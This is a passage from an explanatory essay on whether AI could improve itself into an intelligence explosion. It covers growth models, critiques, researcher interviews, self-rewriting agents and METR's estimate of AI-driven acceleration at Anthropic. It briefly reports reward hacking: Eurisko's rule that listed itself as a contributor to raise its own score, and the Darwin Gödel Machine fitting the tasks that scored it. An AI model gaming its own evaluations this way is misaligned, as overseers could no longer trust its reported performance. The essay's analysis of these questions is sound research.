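Their measure is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If companies respond by increasing computing power per employee by more than 1%, the elasticity is above 1, and employees and computing power are substitutes. Extra researchers can then make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. The condition for an explosion is still that *λ* exceeds *β*.

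If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, the two are complements. With a fixed number of chips, research effort cannot rise above a certain level, however many automated researchers are added. Faster-than-exponential growth would require new ideas to get *easier* to find as *A* rises, and in that case a fixed team of people could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

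Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got two contradictory estimates. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Measured with raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which would make computing power and staff strong substitutes. But the companies' largest models were also growing, which made each experiment near the size of those models more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

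Neither result is solid. Both rest on only 27 data points, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The first result fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the line, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced computing power.

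Whether the gains compound probably depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But a single improvement of this kind would ease the shortage of computing power only once. To end the shortage, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

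### Two calculations from 2026

The standard model has another weakness, which is that enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli notes that, according to the model, some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into tasks, each of which AI either can or can't do, and assumes that doing more of one task makes up only partly for doing too little of another. An explosion then requires fast enough progress of two kinds:

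- Efficiency has to rise, so that the same chips supply more automated labour. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do hold everything else up.
- Capability, meaning the share of tasks that AI can do, has to rise as well. If only capability improves, the same amount of automated labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long METR's tasks take people. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The return on capability is 3.45, far above the required 1, but the return on efficiency is only 1.07. Lowering the return on efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion in this model.

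Tadepalli then reran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. The 49% depends on which inputs Tadepalli considered plausible, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the figure is not the probability of an explosion. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, so capability may be a tighter limit than it looks. Efficiency is usually the weaker of the two, and that finding is more reliable than the 49%. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

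Cunningham and colleagues take a more direct approach and avoid modelling individual tasks. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and ask what would have to happen for progress to accelerate by itself, with no growth in computing power or human labour:

1. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. If effort grows by 15%, efficiency eventually grows by 15% too.
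2. A 15% gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about one point.
3. So the loop sustains itself if one more point makes research at least 15% more productive.

They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, staff at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have needed to make research roughly ten times as productive.

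The true figure is probably below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and labour is only one input to research. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they think each point is becoming more valuable. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The first step of the calculation is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than efficiency, the return is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

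Cunningham and colleagues also explain how progress could speed up for a while and then slow down. Suppose a model spends half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process need no computing power, the whole model becomes only twice as efficient. This pattern seems likely because AI does best at improvements that a program can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster on a chip, and these improvements have a limit. Code that already runs at 50% of the maximum speed can only double in speed. Progress might also be fast only in narrow abilities, with AI getting much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work.

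But both calculations leave out the money that better AI earns, which companies can spend on more chips to improve AI further. This second loop can add to the first, or in principle cause an acceleration by itself, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though investors still fund most of the companies' spending.

Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper said in a note about it that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

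### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. Rapid growth also tends to stop. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed decades before that date, which has now passed.

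Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it. In Bostrom's model, the difficulty of improving AI is inversely proportional to its intelligence. If the AI's design effort also rises in proportion to its intelligence, the exponent in the growth equation is 2, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. To support this model, Bostrom supposes that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law. But the effort that went into chips rose 18-fold. Thorstad is right that history doesn't support an exponent anywhere near 2.

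Thorstad's general reasons for expecting growth to fade are more open to dispute. He argues that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. That is true, but the number of automated researchers also compounds. The return to research compares these two rates, and nobody yet knows which is higher for AI software. His best point here is that research gets harder because of the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face the same difficulty as people.

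Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow everything down. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm can become only ten times faster. That limit holds only while the remaining tenth stays the same size, and in Tadepalli's model it rises because AI keeps taking over more of the remaining work. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues similarly that, across the whole economy, automating new tasks fast enough can offset the drag from tasks that only people can do. But automation doesn't help if the bottleneck is the number of chips available for experiments, so this part of Thorstad's case is still strong.

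Physical limits will certainly stop growth at some point. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Ord accepts that growth must level off, but replies that a model can be useful even if it holds only for a limited range. If *A* grew ten-thousandfold first, the eventual levelling off would be little comfort to anyone living through it. But Ord also thinks that an explosion might stop long before it reached physical limits, because of a shortage of training data or because neural networks can get only so good.

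Finally, Thorstad claims that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. For chess and Go, this result depends on the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so, as Ord points out, one could equally describe a steady rise in Elo as exponential improvement. Ord's point doesn't show which description is correct, and it doesn't apply to weather prediction. But an explosion in the standard model requires only that better software lets the same chips do more research, not that intelligence grows exponentially.

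Thorstad therefore has a good case against confident predictions that AI will become a thousand times as intelligent as people, but a weaker one against predictions of a shorter acceleration, such as a few years in which research moves ten times as fast as now.

### What do AI researchers expect?

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

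Most of the 25 researchers expected AI to get good at programming first and then gradually take over AI research. Those at leading companies mostly thought steady improvements to current methods would be enough to get there, while academics more often thought it would take new ideas. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two said the difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since producing large numbers of ideas is easy.

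The split between companies and universities has several possible explanations. People inside the companies see new models earlier, and one told Field's team that colleagues' past objections had "just turned out to be false". But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics face their own pressures, and one said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

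The interviews show the range of opinion better than they show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom didn't take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants, and they looked for people who disagreed. All the interviews also took place before AI's mathematical results of 2026.

Forecasters were more cautious at about the same time. An August 2025 METR study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, measured progress by effective compute, or training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The median AI expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) gave 8%.

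## Can software improve itself without human-level intelligence?

The standard growth models begin when AI can already do all the research, so they don't cover whether a weaker program could start improving itself earlier. If one could, and kept going, the claim that recursive self-improvement requires human-level software would be false.

Chalmers doubted that such programs exist, but mentioned two candidates. One is evolution, which produced intelligent animals from ancestors with no intelligence. He set it aside because animals don't design their offspring. The other is the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself.

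Chalmers's argument about self-amplifying capacities also weakens the link between self-improvement and general intelligence. If programming skill is such a capacity, the first system could be bad at law, conversation and cooking. But Chalmers also assumes that people can build a system with more of the capacity than they have, which here means a better programmer than any person. The argument therefore allows the starting system to be narrow, but it doesn't show that a mediocre programmer could keep improving itself.

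### Gödel machines

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, in *Gödel Machines*. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary job, a measure of how well it is doing (its utility), and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows of its environment.
2. A proof searcher, which is part of the same code, works through possible proofs.
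3. If it finds a proof that switching to some new program would bring more utility than carrying on with the search, the machine switches.

The new program can change anything and, as Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), can even delete the proof searcher. Each switch is the best available according to the axioms, because the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite.

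The machine needs no intelligence at the start, only the ability to generate and check proofs, so in principle it refutes the claim that self-improvement requires human-level intelligence. But the search is hopeless in practice because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, just as the number of possible strings of code does.

Worse, most useful changes to AI can't feasibly be proved to be improvements. Engineers who change how a language model learns can train it and see whether it improves, but they can't prove in advance that it will, because that depends on the data and on billions of weights. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also prevents the machine from proving that its own axioms are consistent, so it may be unable to justify a successor whose value depends on trusting that successor's proofs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026),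 nobody had a feasible version of the machine until language models arrived, and the systems built since then test their rewrites instead of proving that they help.

### Eurisko

An earlier program had already used testing. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, which explored mathematics using a few hundred rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". It rediscovered prime numbers and then ran out of interesting results. Lenat thought its rules suited the simple set theory it started from but not the number theory it reached, so he wrote a successor, Eurisko, that could also modify its own rules.

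Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Its fleets won the US national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, in 1982. Lenat, who reviewed its results each morning and weeded out the bad ones, gave himself 60% of the credit.

Eurisko's self-improvement didn't last. One of its new rules reached nearly the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of contributors to valuable discoveries. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a deeper reason for the slowdown. AM had stored mathematical ideas as very short Lisp programs, and a small random change to one often gave another meaningful idea. Rules of thumb were longer, and small changes to them mostly gave nonsense. Lenat concluded that the program contained too little knowledge about the world and spent the rest of his career on Cyc, a project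 to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

### AlphaEvolve

Language models largely solve that problem, because the changes they suggest to a program usually make sense. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model modifies the better programs in a population, and an evaluator scores the results. The user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that a person also writes the instructions and the initial code.

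Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to the computers and training software behind its own models. A new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. A better way to divide up large matrix multiplications made one part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its programs, so it slightly sped up the training of models that later versions of AlphaEvolve could use.

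This loop is real but weak. If speeding up one part of the software by 23% cuts training time by only 1%, that part took about 5% of the time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. Faster training also doesn't by itself make the next Gemini better at finding speed-ups.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that works on itself more directly. It edits its own harness, the code around its language model, while the model stays fixed. The system keeps an archive of agents. It repeatedly picks one, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps working agents even if they aren't the best so far, because later versions of a mediocre agent may be excellent. In the original experiments, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and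 from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) re-ran this system with a newer model, along with a variant called the Huxley Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well. Both systems used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, to guide the search. The researchers compared them with their own system, ELITE, which receives no task scores. In each round, ELITE writes seven separate changes to the same agent, checks that each version runs, reads the code and combines the changes that fit together.

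| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 |
| Huxley Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent solved 16 more of the 60 tasks that had guided the search but did slightly worse on other tasks, so most of its gain came from fitting those 60. ELITE's gain carried over better but was much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

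ELITE's gains also came early. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined round by round, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four together added only 5 points, with the score falling twice, and five of the ten rounds changed nothing.

### Does a better agent make a better improver?

None of these scores measures the ability to improve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can keep producing better agents while its method of improving them stays the same. To test whether the method has improved too, researchers can give the old and new agents the same starting point and see which improves it more.

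The 2023 Self-Taught Optimizer came close to this test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of a given program and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its makers then gave it its own code to improve, scoring each version by how well it improved other programs, the ability that matters here. Over a few rounds, the optimizer got better at improving programs with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

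The Darwin Gödel Machine also provides some evidence that software can improve itself without human-level intelligence. Scores rose more when improved agents wrote the changes than when the original agent wrote them all. However, the rules for choosing which agents to modify and for maintaining the archive of agents were fixed throughout.

The most careful attempt so far is AIDE², from the company Weco AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one agent to rewrite the code of another that did AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target. They kept a rewrite only if it did better on data that the agent being rewritten never saw. Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

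The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one about weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search. One accepted change gave the agent a short summary of what it had tried instead of a growing full history. This made typical prompts up to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for trying ideas.

But the engineers' agent, not the improved agents, wrote all 99 rewrites, so the loop was less recursive than it sounds. The accepted rewrites also didn't come any faster as the run went on. They were numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85.

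Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first half of the run do the rewriting in three new runs of 50 steps each. In three other runs, the engineers' agent did the rewriting from the same starting point. Final scores averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The improved agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but the runs varied too much to be sure, and more runs would have cost too much. So AIDE² produced a better researcher, and possibly one as good as the engineers' agent at improving researchers, but the test didn't show that it was better at improving them.

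### Models that edit their own weights

All these agents changed the code around a fixed model. In November 2026 two teams let a model change its own weights without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights tools for reading and editing itself, along with its graded answers to mathematics problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%.

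The model had been losing many answers because it kept writing until it hit a length limit, in one case repeating a single sentence 549 times. The edit changed one setting by the same amount throughout the network, and fewer answers hit the limit. This is useful, but it looks more like correcting a tendency to run on than learning mathematics. The gains also didn't accumulate, because every session started from the original weights. In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the rest.

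In SelfWrite, the system described in *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), the edited model writes the next edit, so gains can build up. Each round produces eight candidates, and the system keeps the best if it beats the current model on 500 problems that the model can't see. Over five rounds, the gains on these problems were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points, a total of 2.5. On another 500 problems not used for selection, the total gain was 1.45 points. The smaller figure is more trustworthy because the best of eight candidates usually scores well partly by luck. The edited models could still find improvements, but there is no sign that they were getting better at finding them.

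### Why do the gains level off?

One cause is that the underlying model doesn't change. Suppose an agent's proposals score anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The best of nine proposals averages 90, and the best of 99 averages 99. More tries bring the best score closer to 100 but never past it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that returns diminish in this way as long as the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed. They suggest that rewriting the harness could enlarge the set even if the model stays the same. They propose an experiment to test this but haven't run it. ELITE and AIDE² give the idea some support, because new tools and search methods let the same models do more. But the model still has to generate the new tools, and in ELITE most of the benefit came from the first batch.

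Weak feedback is another cause. A loop that keeps changes because they raise a score will also keep changes that raise only the score, as Eurisko did with its credit-claiming rule and the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its 60 tasks. Noise in the score has a similar effect. If AIDE² accepts a worse agent because of a lucky result, all later rewrites start from that agent. ELITE avoids some of this by not using task scores, but it then can't detect when it has got worse, so it accepted changes that lowered its performance. It still depends on basic checks that the code runs. Without them, its average over the three benchmarks fell from 62.7% before the search to 52.0% after it.

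Good feedback takes a lot of computing power. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens that self-improving agents used on series of programming tasks. In three of the methods, checking changes took 75% to 94% of the tokens used for self-improvement. On one series of 89 tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had and 182 million to do the tasks. A much simpler agent, which only kept a short page of notes on its failures, did at least as well as all three methods and used about two-thirds fewer tokens in total. The comparison puts the elaborate methods at a disadvantage, because an improvement has only about a hundred tasks in which to make up for the tokens used to produce it. A company that runs the same agent millions of times can justify far more checking. But larger changes also take more time and computing power to check. Testing a new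 harness takes hours, and testing a new way to train large models takes a training run, which is subject to the limits on computing power.

### Is there a threshold?

A more ambitious explanation is that today's systems are below some critical level of ability, and that gains will continue once software passes it. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s studied machines that build other machines. He thought that machines below a certain complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make more complex ones, so complexity can grow explosively.

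In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that the threshold for language models is introspection, meaning the ability to simulate one's own workings and choose what to modify. They start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain and use a complete description of itself. They say current models have only partial access to their own workings. They acknowledge that nobody has a measure of complexity on which to mark the threshold, and that Kleene's theorem alone doesn't show that current models fall below it.

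Even if the threshold exists, it needn't be near human level. A program that prints its own source code can be a line or two long, and bacteria passed von Neumann's threshold billions of years ago. People don't have complete introspection. AI researchers can't inspect their own synapses, but they have improved AI for decades by working on a system other than themselves. An AI could do the same, so complete introspection can't be necessary for the kind of self-improvement that Good described.

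The best experimental evidence for a threshold comes from Fan and colleagues, who gave the same task to four sizes of one model. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion versions added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion version broke itself and withdrew its edits at the last moment, while the 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion version measured how its successful and failed answers differed inside the network, tested its edits and dropped the harmful ones. The Self-Taught Optimizer's decline with GPT-3.5 fits the same pattern.

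Making useful changes therefore probably requires some minimum ability, and that minimum is well below human level, since a model with 27 billion weights is small by current standards. Its exact level is uncertain because the comparison covers only one family of models, with very few sessions for each size. At the answer length that all four sizes shared, even the largest model withdrew its edit. A first useful edit also doesn't show that more will follow.

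Continued gains may not require any special ability. Suppose each improvement makes possible a further improvement *r* times as large. If the first gain is *g*, the total is

*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … = *g* / (1 − *r*).

When *r* is 0.5, the total is twice the first gain, and when *r* is 0.9, it is ten times. When *r* is 1, the total grows without limit. If *r* rose gradually from 0.9 to 1, the loop would seem to have crossed a threshold, even though the software had not changed in kind.

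In the experiments so far, *r* is well below 1. SelfWrite gained 2.5 points in total after a first gain of 1.2, which implies an *r* of about 0.5. The ELITE run gained 26.7 points in total after a first gain of 21.7, which implies an *r* of about 0.2. These are crude figures from short runs, and a benchmark score can't go above 100%, which makes *r* look smaller than it is. They also come from loops in which the underlying model, or the way it learns, never improves. In practice, developers replace their models several times a year, and each replacement raises the limit that the old harness was approaching. People still do part of the work of developing new models, and how far the whole loop can go depends on how much of that work AI takes over.

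## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies increasingly use their current model to build the next one. In June 2026 Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on how much of this work its model Claude does. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was a few per cent.

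The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. People also use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, so probably nobody would have done it without Claude.

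### Can Claude do research as well as write code?

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends on how wasteful the starting code is, and engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the code they use for large models, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, but it covers only work where someone has set the goal and success can be measured by timing the code.

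A second experiment gave Claude more freedom. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. They measure how much of the gap a method closes between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% closes half the gap.

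Two researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents then recovered 97%. They came up with the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings with each other. They worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times what two people do in a week, but the computing cost only about $18,000, or $22 an hour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

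Anthropic also tested whether Claude can tell what to try next in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, such as following a false lead about why a training run kept crashing. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

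The test favours the models because it uses only moments when the researcher chose badly. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. On these figures, a model with Mythos Preview's score would have the better idea more than half the time only if over two-thirds of a researcher's decisions were bad. The improvement from 51% to 64% is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the people it works with.

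### How far can staff judge their own productivity?

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was a fourfold productivity gain from working with Mythos Preview, compared with using no AI at all. A METR trial in early 2025 gives good reason to doubt such estimates. Experienced programmers in the trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Anthropic cites METR's research on the subject and expects the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold.

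*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and technical staff who did all their work four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

People can get faster without producing much more of value. Suppose a researcher used to draw one chart an hour by hand and now has an AI draw ten in the same time. The researcher makes charts ten times as fast, but the extra nine may be worth little. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked respondents separately about their speed and about the value of their work to their team.

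There are also reasons to think the gains are substantial. In METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that merging eight times as much code implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers under standard economic assumptions. To illustrate this kind of argument, suppose that a third of the value of research comes from code and that the other inputs don't change. If output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. The argument assumes the extra code is about as useful as the old code.

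Controlled trials, by contrast, have started to underestimate how much AI speeds up programmers. METR (2026) found that its later study of programmers was missing some of the tasks where they expected AI to help most, and probably also the people who use AI most. METR concluded that its estimate was likely a lower bound.

### METR's outside estimate

A better approach is to measure how fast the models improve rather than ask people how productive they feel. METR did this for Anthropic and published the result in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

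Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. They compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| What METR compared | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
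| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in a single year. METR's overall judgement was that progress was "around twice" as fast, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Understated early results would weaken the headline estimate, because they would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

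It also matters whether progress became faster or just jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that, judging by the public models alone, Mythos could have been a single large step after which the old pace resumed. That explanation is much harder to sustain when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz, who thinks the acceleration was already obvious, adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

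The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how far the scores reflect wider ability. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on many of its tests, which makes further progress hard to measure. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic lowered its confidence in its own assessment for this reason.

Readers can't check most of the rest of METR's case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. A check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable was also planned, but Anthropic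 dropped it before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR has some independence from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

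Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

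The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. Anthropic later told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the published evidence shows that the company has already crossed it.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

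METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, and if the true speed-up is 1.4 times, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the explanation. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for the 80% figure.

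If the guess is roughly right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than it speeds up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If growth doubles and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
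2. Better algorithms take both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so getting two to three times the progress from labour alone takes four to nine times as much of it.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

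Anthropic staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelvefold from their internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The agreement is weak support, because people have judged their own productivity badly before and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions.

The most doubtful assumption is that labour accounts for all of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in computing power for training, not for experiments.

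Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling only labour multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Labour alone therefore accounts for 46% of the gain, and Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic is below half. Accounting for added computing power also reduces Cotra's figure, because in her model doubling the computing power available for experiments halves the extra labour needed.

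AI would still have indirectly caused the other half if the company bought the chips because AI had made them more useful. But a loop that depends on buying more chips can continue only while someone pays for them, so a government or an investor could slow it down more easily.

### What have OpenAI and Google disclosed?

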